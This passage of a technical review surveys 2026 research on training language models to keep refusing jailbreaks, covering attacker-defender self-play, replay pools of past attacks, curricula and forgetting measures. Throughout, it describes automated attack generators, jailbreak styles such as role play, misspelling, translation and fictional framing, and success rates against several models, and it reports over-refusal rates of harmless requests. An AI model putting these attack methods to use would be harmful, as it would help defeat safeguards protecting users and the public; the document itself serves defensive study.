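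Without a defence, most of these attacks succeed 75 to 96 percent of the time, so both methods greatly reduce their success. The loss in ordinary performance is less clear. All the training goals are harmful, and the reward includes no penalty for refusing a harmless request. After training, the Qwen model refused 25.3 percent of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, compared with 29.6 percent for ACE-Safety. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original model, so any increase is unknown. The Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5 to 72.6 percent.

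### What the ablations measure

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the system by replacing UCB with uniformly random replay, removing replay, or splitting the attacker and defender into separate models. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, averaged over the six attacks.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Safety Self-Play | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
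| Random replay | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| No replay | 5.1 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Separate attacker and defender | 6.2 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Random replay lowered the average by about a point or less compared with no replay. Replacing random choice with UCB lowered it by a further two points on three of the models and by 0.3 on Mistral. Random replay did better than UCB in 4 of the 24 model-attack combinations.

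It's surprising that the choice of items should matter more than replay itself, given how well random choice has done in other experiments. Since the score depends mostly on the number of replays, the benefit may come from replaying each failure soon after it appears. A version that ignored severity and replayed the least-replayed items would test this. The comparison with no replay is also weak because replay adds examples to each batch, and Wang and colleagues don't say that they gave the version without it extra fresh examples to compensate.

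These ablations compare the final success rates of outside attacks, so they don't measure forgetting. A lower rate could mean that the defender learned more, forgot less, or both.

The paper's direct argument about forgetting relies on reward curves. Without replay, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirror each other and swing around 0.5, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a cycle of catastrophic forgetting. But the two rewards add up to 1, so they would mirror each other with or without forgetting. The swings could also occur if the attacker kept finding new weaknesses while the defender kept all its old refusals.

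With replay, both curves trend upwards. They couldn't both rise if they averaged over the same answers, so they presumably include replayed items, which differ between the two roles. The rise may then reflect progress on stored failures, but it doesn't show what happened to attacks that had left the pool.

The deleted prompts could be used to test for forgetting. Wang and colleagues could save each prompt, collect several answers to it when it is deleted, and collect several more from the final defender. Unsafe answers in the first set would identify lucky refusals, and an increase in unsafe answers in the second set would indicate forgetting.

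### MAGIC: separate models and no replay

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) uses separate models for attack and defence, and argues that a single model trained for both roles receives conflicting gradients. The ablation of Safety Self-Play suggests the reverse, since splitting the roles raised the attack success rate in all 24 combinations, and by more than removing replay did. MAGIC did beat Self-RedTeam, which shares weights between the two roles. On Qwen2.5-7B, adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded 19.8 percent of the time after MAGIC and 44.2 percent after Self-RedTeam. But MAGIC also prepares its attacker differently and uses another judge during training, so this comparison doesn't show whether two models are better than one.

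The attacker's preparation uses SorryBench, a set of 440 harmful prompts, each rewritten in 20 ways, such as role play, misspelling and translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes reasoning that leads from the original prompt to each rewrite, and the attacker learns to imitate both the reasoning and the rewrite. It also learns from 20,000 harmless prompts rewritten to look suspicious.

The two models then take turns, starting with the defender. For 15 steps, the attacker's weights stay fixed while it rewrites seed prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The defender gives four answers to each rewrite, and the judge, Qwen3Guard, labels them. The defender's reward is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, plus or minus 0.5 for whether it was right to refuse. The update, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the others for the same prompt:

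$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)} .$$

If the defender refuses a harmful prompt three times and complies once, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Each refusal gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 0.58 and the unsafe answer gets −1.73, so the update makes refusal more likely. The defender's weights then stay fixed for 15 steps while the attacker trains. The attacker writes four versions of each seed and receives the opposite reward, plus a small reward for using the required format.

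When MAGIC's defender refuses a prompt all four times, the rewards are equal, so comparing them does not change the defender. An old attack therefore corrects the defender only after it stops refusing that attack every time, and only if the attacker still writes it. MAGIC stores no attacks for replay and, unlike Self-RedTeam, sets the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero.

Wen and colleagues found that the attacker changed its techniques during training. They sampled its prompts every 20 steps and had a larger model sort them into 20 categories. Several techniques that were common in the SorryBench data became rare, while stacked conditions and claims of a legitimate purpose became more common. The attacker also combined techniques, in one case turning a request for a blog post about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory into a role play and translating it into French. The defender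 could therefore forget how to refuse prompts that use the techniques that became rare, but Wen and colleagues don't report whether it did.

### An equilibrium that training need not reach

Wen and colleagues treat the exchange as a game in which the attacker writes a prompt and the defender sees it before answering. Their solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never writes, and the attacker chooses the best prompts against that defender.

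They prove that such a defender is always safe, as long as each prompt has some refusal or other safe answer with a reward of at least 0. Let $M(x)$ be the highest reward that any answer to prompt $x$ can earn. The safe answer guarantees that $M(x) \geq 0$. If the defender sometimes gave an answer worth less than $M(x)$, its average reward would be below $M(x)$, and it could do better by dropping that answer. At equilibrium, therefore,

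$$r_D(x,y) = M(x) \geq 0$$

for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$ that the defender might give.

This is stronger than the guarantee for Self-RedTeam, which covers only the average. A defender that scores 1 on nine answers out of ten and −1 on the tenth averages 0.8, so it meets the weaker guarantee even though one answer in ten is unsafe.

The stronger result depends on a stronger assumption, that the defender answers every possible prompt as well as possible. The proof uses only this assumption and does not involve the attacker. Training against an attacker has yet to be shown to produce such a defender.

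Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the two models in turn. But the defender trains for only 15 steps at a time, on prompts from one version of the attacker. The equilibrium condition also covers every attack that the attacker has abandoned, and the defender gets no training on those. As with Self-RedTeam, the defender could stop refusing those attacks and still do well against the current attacker.

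Wen and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender on 320 harmful requests to follow both sides over time. The attacker improved early, the defender adapted quickly, and the results then settled, which they interpret as approaching an equilibrium. Results would also settle if the attacker got stuck, and Yu and colleagues later found that MAGIC's attacker ended up weaker against unfamiliar models than an untrained one. The same test could show whether later defenders did worse against earlier attackers, but Wen and colleagues describe the overall trend without discussing this.

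Their ablation on Qwen2.5-7B adds some indirect evidence. The first column gives the success rate of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The other columns give the share of harmless prompts that the defender answered.

| Training | Harmful prompts succeed | Answers harmless prompts that look like attacks | Answers harmless prompts in XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Against a fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
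| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender trained against a fixed attacker resisted more attacks than the one trained with full MAGIC, but it also refused more harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trade-off. Training against a changing attacker therefore seems to have mainly reduced over-refusal. Harmful prompts may have succeeded more often under full MAGIC partly because the defender forgot how to refuse attacks that its attacker had stopped using, since a fixed attacker doesn't abandon techniques. But a defender that is more willing to answer in general would produce the same result.

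### A matrix that shows the loss

The clearest example of such a matrix comes from a study of wind turbines, not language models. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (April 2026), Quick, Nilsen and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated farm of two turbines against adversaries that falsified the sensor readings. They tested every controller against every adversary, with random sensor errors, and with accurate readings. In one method, each new controller trained only against the newest adversary. The controller from iteration 6 could no longer handle random errors, and the one from iteration 9 could no longer handle accurate readings. The same method also produced the most robust controller, at iteration 7. In its worst case, that controller generated 7.9 percent more power than turbines without coordinated steering, while a controller trained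 on random errors generated 39 percent less. A second method, which trained each controller against all earlier adversaries, usually did better with accurate readings, but its controllers also lost this ability after iteration 8. Quick and colleagues warn that training with different random seeds would almost certainly change the results, so the study is better evidence that a matrix can reveal forgetting than that either method is superior.

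## 2026: ordering by difficulty, choosing by failure type, and limiting the update

Storing past failures is one way to keep a defender from losing its refusals. Other methods published in 2026 order the training examples by difficulty, choose among types of failure, or try to make earlier learning harder to undo.

### Ordering examples by difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, propose a curriculum called Staged-Competence. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method in which each example consists of a prompt $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. DPO compares the model $\pi$ with a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and minimizes

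$$-\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)} .$$

Here $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To score difficulty, the model answers each prompt once before its safety training. A small text encoder then converts this answer $\hat y$, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into vectors $e$, which point in similar directions when the texts are similar. The score is the margin

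$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-}) .$$

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.2. Another pair with similarities of 0.4 and 0.8 has a margin of −0.4, so it counts as harder.

The score depends on the model, but it measures resemblance rather than safety, so a safe answer that discusses the topic at length may look more like an unsafe answer than a brief refusal does. The scoring happens only once, so the order doesn't change as the model improves.

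#### How often the model sees each pair

Staged-Competence sorts the pairs from easy to hard, splits them into three equal buckets and trains on one bucket at a time, with enough steps for five passes through each. Within a bucket, it draws only from the easiest share $c(t)$ of the pairs, which grows over the $T$ steps of the stage:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2} .$$

The starting share $c_0$ is 1 percent. Half the bucket is available a quarter of the way through the stage, and the harder half is added over the remaining three-quarters.

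This rule also changes how often the model sees each pair. Let $d$ be a pair's position in its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If $c_0$ is close to zero, the pair becomes available after a fraction $d^2$ of the stage. Adding up its chances of selection from then on gives

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d)$$

times the average number of appearances. In five passes' worth of training, the easiest pairs appear about ten times each, a pair in the middle appears five times, and a pair nine-tenths of the way up appears once. The model hardly trains on the hardest pairs in each bucket at all.

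#### Why the reference model changes

At the end of each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next, because DPO updates shrink as the model moves away from its reference. The size of the update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is about 0.05 if $h$ has reached 30. With a new reference, $h$ returns to zero and the factor to 0.5, so the next bucket can change the model about ten times as much.

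In the experiments, the gap between the model's preference for safe answers and for unsafe ones jumped each time the reference changed, and ended about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO. The new reference also anchors the model to what it learned in the previous stage. But it lets the model drift further from where it started, and later stages never return to the earlier buckets.

#### Results, and the missing test of easy cases

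Kumar and colleagues trained three models whose built-in refusals other developers had already removed. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers across three benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Easy to hard, all pairs used equally | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
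| Competence sampling in a single stage | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Three stages with new references, random order within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

Across the three models, Staged-Competence cut the rate from 23.5 to 9.9 percent. Over five jailbreak attacks, it cut the average ASR from 37.4 to 20.9 percent, though the improvement against PAIR on Llama was within the variation between runs. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at about 1 percent or less, and accuracy on MMLU fell by one to three points.

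The Qwen results raise doubts about whether the order produces the gain. Using all pairs equally often, from easy to hard, improved results by less than four points, while competence sampling, which also goes from easy to hard, improved them by 19. Competence sampling may do better because it seldom uses the hardest pairs, some of which may be mislabeled. Kumar and colleagues had to discard 88 percent of their source data because the answer labeled safe was unsafe or the one labeled unsafe was safe. A run in random order, with each pair appearing as often as it does under competence sampling, would test this explanation. On Llama, however, using all pairs equally often in easy-to-hard order did slightly better than competence sampling.

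The benefit extended to topics with little training data. The harmful-answer rate fell by about three-quarters both for kinds of harm that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts (from 29.7 to 7.5 percent) and for the others (from 16.5 to 4.4 percent).

Kumar and colleagues didn't retest the easy pairs separately after the hard stages. They report how often the final model gives the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one on 2,185 held-out pairs of all difficulties. On Llama, this rate was 88.9 percent with standard DPO and 90.0 percent with staged training. A model that did three points worse on the easiest third, no better on the middle third and six points better on the hardest would show about the same overall improvement. Scoring the held-out pairs for difficulty and testing each third after every stage would reveal any loss on the easy pairs.

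The experiments also order pairs of answers rather than types of attack, and most start from a model with no earlier refusals to forget. They are good evidence that a curriculum can produce refusals that generalize well, but they don't show whether it prevents forgetting.

### Choosing among types of failure

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, use a bandit algorithm to choose among types of failure, but their work isn't about refusals. Their main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a second task, FEVER, the classifier checks factual claims against evidence. The main classifier, RoBERTa-base, has 125 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot.

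In each round, a language model writes new test sentences. The system keeps those that the classifier gets wrong, if three judge models all agree on the correct label. It then groups the mistakes by text similarity, and these groups are the bandit's options. One group might contain mostly errors about negation, and another mostly errors about numbers.

UCB and Thompson sampling count the successes of each option over time, which they couldn't do here because the groups change from round to round. Kazoom and colleagues instead use a contextual bandit, which chooses using a description of each option. This description, or context, includes the group's size, the classifier's average loss and uncertainty on the group, how new the group is compared with earlier choices, and the rewards that similar groups earned before. A small neural network converts the context into a probability of including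 the group in training.

Selected groups share a fixed budget of examples in proportion to their size. For example, if the bandit selects groups of 600 and 100 mistakes and the budget is 350, it draws 300 from the first and 50 from the second.

After the classifier has retrained, the bandit receives the reward

$$G = \Delta_{\text{rob}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}} .$$

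The first term is the gain in accuracy on a validation set of difficult examples, the second is any loss of accuracy on ordinary examples, and the third is the share of the budget used. The third term can have little influence, because the system normally fills the whole budget whichever groups it selects.

All the selected groups receive the same reward, so if training on negation helps and training on numbers does harm, the bandit can learn this only by selecting them in different combinations over several rounds. Credit assignment is also hard in CAS, but CAS gets new measurements at every training step, while this bandit gets one number per round of retraining.

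The forgetting term covers only the original task. If the third round undoes a repair from the first, the bandit's reward falls only if the difficult validation examples happen to include that kind of mistake. To protect earlier refusals, a developer could save prompts from each group of successful attacks and subtract any rise in their attack success rate from the reward.

Kazoom and colleagues also mix original examples into each round so that the classifier doesn't forget its ordinary task. On SNLI, a standard inference benchmark, accuracy was 90.5 percent after training on adversarial examples alone, 90.8 percent with equal parts original and adversarial, and 92.6 percent with the best mixture. They describe that mixture as one original example for every four adversarial ones, which would mean that a smaller share of original data helped more than an equal share. If the ratio is actually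 reversed, accuracy rose with the share of original data, which would be less surprising.

The full method raised accuracy on MultiNLI, another inference benchmark, from 54.7 to 72.0 percent. Without the judges' check on the labels, it reached 70.0 percent. The main results include no version that picks the groups at random, so it's unclear how much the bandit contributes.

### No direct test of a bandit over attack generators

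The most useful experiment for a developer would use a bandit to choose among several attack generators during safety training, then report forgetting for each generator. A brief search of preprints published since June 2025 found no such study, though it could easily have missed one. The closest match, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), uses a bandit to help an attacker choose among 70 jailbreaks. The target models never change, so they cannot learn or forget anything from the attacks.

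There is better evidence that the choice of attack matters. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attack generator and training a defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse the generator's successful attacks. The generator gets no examples of jailbreaks. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for how well that answer serves the original harmful request, so it gets no reward for a rewrite that gets an answer only by making the request harmless.

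They then trained a second defender the same way on attacks from PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to refusals. The table shows the change in the StrongREJECT score on prompts from BeaverTails, one of two test sets. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a detailed, convincing harmful answer than for a vague one.

| Test attack | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE attacks |
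|---|---|---|
| PAIR | −87% | −28% |
| TAP (tree search over rewrites) | −9% | −46% |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | −13% | −51% |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | +1% | −49% |

Training on PAIR gave strong protection against PAIR but little against the other three attacks. Training on attacks from CHASE gave weaker protection against PAIR but much more against the other three. A schedule that rewards only progress on the attack in training would reward the large gain on PAIR without accounting for how little it carried over. However, each defender trained on one source of attacks, so the experiment tests transfer, not the effect of training on one source after another.

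### Making refusals survive later training

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* changes the original safety training and places no special requirements on what comes later. Its method, FRPO, assumes only that later training will move the model a limited distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new distributions over answers. FRPO then looks for a model $\pi$ whose reward would stay high even after the most damaging change $Q$ within that distance:

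$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\ \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\,\leq\,\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] .$$

A rare unsafe answer is harder to bring back than a common one. If a defender answers a prompt unsafely 10 percent of the time, a change with a KL divergence of about 0.15 could raise this to 30 percent. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent, a change of the same size could raise it to only about 5 percent.

FRPO doesn't have to search through possible changes, because the inner minimum has a known form. For a fixed value of $\lambda$, training maximizes

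$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

averaged over prompts, along with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. When $\lambda$ is very large, this is the ordinary average reward. When it is small, low rewards dominate. For example, a defender that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. Another that earns 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth has a higher average, 0.9, but with $\lambda$ at 0.2 it scores only 0.45.

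The theory also suggests a value for $\lambda$, roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. With the divergences measured after fine-tuning, this formula gives values from 0.09 to 0.35, a range that includes the 0.2 that worked well in practice. But the derivation uses the divergence of whole answers, while the measurements are averages per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the total divergence would be about 100 times as large and the suggested $\lambda$ about a tenth as large, so the match is weaker support for the theory than it appears.

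The experiments are more convincing. FRPO preserved refusals better than GRPO, the method it modifies, whether the later training used GSM8K or Alpaca. The FRPO version of Mistral learned the mathematics just as well, so it did not keep its refusals by failing to learn. When the later training used reinforcement learning to reward helpfulness, smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but made the model slightly less helpful.

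Replay, which mixed new answers to 5 percent of the safety prompts into the GSM8K data, preserved more of the safety reward. Combining replay with FRPO worked best, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

None of this later training was against new attacks. FRPO might help with that kind of training too, since it doesn't depend on what the model is later trained to do. But both the reward and the limit on the change are averages over prompts. If role play made up 5 percent of the prompts and all the change fell on it, the divergence for role play could be 20 times the average. A developer who cares about each attack type would need to check each one separately.

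### What frozen weights protect

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the update by freezing the model's original weights and training a small add-on. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA ,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their width and $\alpha$ sets the size of the add-on. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 16, as in CHASE's defender, the add-on has 131,072 trainable numbers compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

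Markasserithodi and colleagues leave harmless prompts out of the first stage of the defender's training. They justify this by claiming that LoRA "structurally prevents catastrophic forgetting" because it leaves the base weights unchanged. Removing the LoRA add-on does restore the original model exactly, but the deployed model uses the sum of the base weights and the add-on, so a change to the add-on can alter any behaviour that depends on that sum.

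Refusals learned from earlier attacks are even less protected if they are stored in the add-on itself. Suppose a frozen weight is 1.0 and training against role play adds 0.5, giving 1.5. If training against misspelling then changes the addition from 0.5 to −0.2, the total is 0.8. The frozen weight hasn't changed, but the model has lost whatever it learned from role play by moving to 1.5. The gradients of two attacks can conflict in the add-on just as they can in the full set of weights.

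CHASE's own results contradict the claim. After the first round, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in reasoning-heavy subjects. The defender also answered only 44 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, although it refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts. The defender's training includes a second stage that mixes in harmless conversations and plain harmful requests that the model already refused, so Markasserithodi and colleagues don't rely on LoRA alone to preserve old behaviour.

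They also tested the defender after three rounds. The table gives its refusal rate, in percent, under attacks on 100 JailbreakBench prompts that were not used in training.

| Attack | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 11 | 11 | 31 | 45 |
| TAP | 41 | 66 | 81 | 87 |
| AutoDAN | 38 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| PAP | 9 | 43 | 66 | 76 |
| Translation into less common languages | 92 | 77 | 78 | 79 |

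In the last row, the defender seems to have lost a refusal while training against other attacks, and two further rounds barely restored it. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the loss to safety weakening across languages during LoRA training. However, refusal of translated prompts from BeaverTails rose from 54 to 69 percent in the first round, so the average over the two test sets didn't change. The defender trained on PAIR attacks did about as badly on the translated JailbreakBench prompts, which suggests that the cause may be the training procedure rather than the particular attacks. For example, the harmless conversations in the second stage may have made the defender more willing to answer.

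The defender improved on all the test attacks between the first and third rounds, so there is no sign that a later round undid the gains from an earlier one. But Markasserithodi and colleagues did not test later defenders on the first generator's attacks, where such a loss would be easiest to find.

LoRA may still slow forgetting. In a separate experiment, *Robust Policy Optimization* trained models on mathematics and then on programming. It used LoRA for the second stage because full fine-tuning had substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics. Even with LoRA, a model first trained with GRPO fell from 73.0 to 42.3 percent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The best FRPO model started at the same accuracy and fell to 64.5 percent. Both models scored about 62 percent on the programming test.

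A developer could protect earlier add-ons completely by freezing each one and training a new one for the next attack. If the model uses all the add-ons at once, the new one can still change the model's responses to old attacks. If the model uses one at a time, it has to identify the attack first, and that step is also the weak point of the routing method for image classifiers.

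## November 2026: a replay pool that tracks which attacks are still dangerous

DACE, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, goes back to storing past attacks. It keeps a running estimate of how dangerous each attack still is, whereas Safety Self-Play deletes an attack after one safe answer. It also rewards the attacker for combinations of topic and style that are rare in the pool, because replay can't protect refusals of attacks that the attacker never writes.

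### Why attackers narrow

The narrowing of attacks that Active Attacks was designed to counter also appears when attacker and defender take turns training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured it in three training runs. The attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. The defender, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, trained on the successful attacks. Tava measured variety by converting the attacks on each request into vectors with a text encoder and averaging the distances between the vectors.

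Over 24 attacker updates, the average distance fell by 37 to 39 percent. The share of test requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4 percent or less to between 58 and 85 percent. Hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction, made up 14 percent of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63 percent in the last three. The attacks also grew longer, which may explain some of the lost variety, because longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, the average distance fell by 28 to 32 percent.

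A changing defender might cause the narrowing by leaving fewer attacks that work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by freezing the defender. The attacks still narrowed, which shows that narrowing can happen without any change in the defender. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 50 percent of its original variety against the frozen defender and 89 percent against one that kept training. After 24 updates, the figures were 52 and 55 percent. Each version had only one run, and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, so the early gap may be chance.

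The reward is a more likely cause of the narrowing. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole at every update, including the first. Rewarding only success therefore trains the attacker to produce a smaller set of attacks, and the next batch comes from this narrowed attacker. By the end of the frozen run, 80 to 92 percent of the training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks on the same request still shared few three-word sequences, so a reward for new wording might not have prevented the narrowing.

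### A reward for sparse cells

DACE therefore rewards new strategies instead of new wording. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories, such as hate, privacy and non-violent crimes, and 10 styles, such as role play, misspelling and emotional manipulation. The attacker must name one of the 120 cells before it writes each attack. It first learns this format from about 40,000 examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

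Let $p_b$ be the share of stored attacks in cell $b$. The entropy of the pool,

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b ,$$

is highest when the attacks are spread evenly over the grid. If $\Delta H_b$ is the change in entropy from adding one attack to cell $b$, the coverage reward for that attack is

$$R_{\text{div}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta H_b}{\max_{c}\, \Delta H_{c}}\right) .$$

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 attacks, with 20 in each of 40 cells, 5 in each of another 40, and none in the rest. An attack in an empty cell raises the entropy by only 0.0037, which is too little to affect training, but dividing by the largest possible gain gives a reward of 1. An attack in a cell with 5 attacks gets 0.27, and one in a cell with 20 gets 0. The attacker receives the full coverage reward if the attack succeeds and half if it fails. It also receives the opposite of the defender's reward and a small reward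 for correct format.

The attacker could collect the coverage reward by naming a sparse cell and then writing an attack that doesn't fit it. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier agreed with the attacker on both topic and style for 94 to 96 percent of the attacks, with no downward trend.

DACE's attacker is much stronger than MAGIC's against models it never trained on. On 600 harmful requests put to four such models, an untrained attacker succeeded 33 percent of the time on average. MAGIC's attacker reached 44 percent after 150 training steps, then fell to 14 percent after 300. DACE's reached 63 percent after 150 steps and 68 percent after 300. It also did better as a component of AutoDAN-Turbo, a search program that builds a library of strategies. With DACE's attacker, the program succeeded on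 15.0 percent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 12.2 percent with MAGIC's, and on 20.9 percent of requests to GPT-5.5, compared with 12.8 percent.

The evidence that DACE's attacker is more varied than MAGIC's is mixed. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks fell into 88 percent of the cells and MAGIC's into 46 percent. But DACE's attacker used most of its cells rarely, so the entropies were close, at 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to an even spread over 32 and 29 cells. Yu and colleagues define strategy collapse by low entropy, and on that measure the two attackers hardly differ.

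### Estimating which attacks still work

The pool holds up to 4,000 attacks and keeps a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$ for each. Only successful attacks enter, so a new one starts with counts of (1, 0). The estimate of its threat is the mean of a $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$ distribution:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f} .$$

Training lasts ten rounds, and each round goes as follows.

1. Multiply every $s$ and $f$ in the pool by 0.9.
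2. Train the attacker for 15 steps against a fixed defender, and add its new successes to the pool.
3. Train the defender for 15 steps. At each step, the attacker writes 64 fresh attacks. Thompson sampling draws a value from every stored attack's distribution, and the 32 attacks with the highest draws join the batch. The defender gives four answers to each of the 96 prompts.
4. After each of these steps, add 1 to $s$ for a replayed attack if any of its four answers was unsafe, and otherwise add 1 to $f$. Remove the attack if $\hat p$ is below 0.45 and $s+f$ is above 2. Add any fresh attacks that succeeded.

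The decay discounts old evidence, much as Russo and colleagues do. It also widens the distribution, which makes an attack's draws less predictable. With replay, the defender must give 50% more answers in its own stage.

As in MAGIC, the GRPO update compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. This matters more in a mixed batch, because replayed attacks are usually harder to refuse than fresh ones. If the update compared answers across the whole batch, refusals of an easy fresh attack and a hard old one would get different credit because of the other answers in the batch.

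### One attack's path through the pool

The table follows an attack that DACE replays once per round and that the defender resists each time.

| Event | $s$ | $f$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the pool | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Next round: decay | 0.9 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Replay with four safe answers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Following round: decay | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Replay with four safe answers | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

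The attack survives the first safe replay because its estimate, 0.49, is above the threshold. After the second, the estimate is 0.38 and the counts add up to 2.71, so DACE removes the attack. If one of the last four answers had been unsafe, the estimate would have risen to 0.60 and the attack would have stayed. In one appendix, Yu and colleagues say the earliest possible removal is later, but according to another appendix and the algorithm itself, two safe replays are enough, and both can happen within the same round.

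This rule is much stricter than Safety Self-Play's. It requires eight safe answers in a row, and an attack that succeeds 70 percent of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing them.

It is less reliable for attacks that succeed occasionally. A replay counts as a success if any of its four answers is unsafe, so an attack that works on 10 percent of answers succeeds in about 34 percent of replays. The chance of two safe replays in a row is 43 percent. More replays would not keep this attack in the pool, because its estimated success rate would settle near 0.34, below the threshold of 0.45. With plenty of data, an attack would have to work on about 14 percent of answers to reach that threshold. DACE is therefore built to drop an attack that works one time in ten, although someone who tried it ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding.

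### Few attacks get a second replay

The pool can be far larger than the number of replay slots. Ten rounds of 15 defender steps provide 4,800 replays, which is little more than one per attack in a full pool.

Choosing the 32 highest draws also strongly favours attacks with no recorded failure. Suppose the pool holds 4,000 attacks with counts of (1, 0). A draw then has to be about 0.996 or higher to make the top 32, so each of these attacks has a 0.8 percent chance of being chosen at every step. An attack with counts of (0.9, 1), after one safe replay, has a chance of about 0.004 percent. It remains in the pool, but DACE is very unlikely to test it again while the pool holds so many untested attacks.

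The pool's average estimate would stay between 0.58 and 0.67 even if DACE never replayed anything, so the average is weak evidence that replay keeps the records up to date. Yu and colleagues cite it as evidence because it stays between about 0.6 and 0.7, whereas they expect the average of a neglected pool to drift down to 0.5. But this drift is slow, and an attack that enters in the first round and is never replayed still has an estimate of 0.58 in the tenth.

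### A forgetting measure that misses relapses

Yu and colleagues define forgetting with a statistic $F$. Let $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ be the set of attacks that succeeded at time $t_0$. Then

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big] ,$$

and the defender has forgotten if $F$ exceeds some positive tolerance.

$F$ can miss forgetting because it compares the current defender with the one the attacks in the set had just beaten, which had not yet learned to refuse them. Suppose an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time when it enters the pool, 10 percent after training, and 50 percent at the end. $F$ is 50 − 80 = −30 points, which looks like an improvement, although the defender has lost 40 of the 70 points it had gained. The measure of Chaudhry and colleagues starts from the best earlier result and gives 50 − 10 = 40 points of forgetting.

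Selection can lower $F$ further. If a developer estimated the starting ASR from the same answers used to select attacks for the set, lucky successes would make the estimate too high. $F$ would then be negative even for a defender that never changed.

### Removing one part at a time

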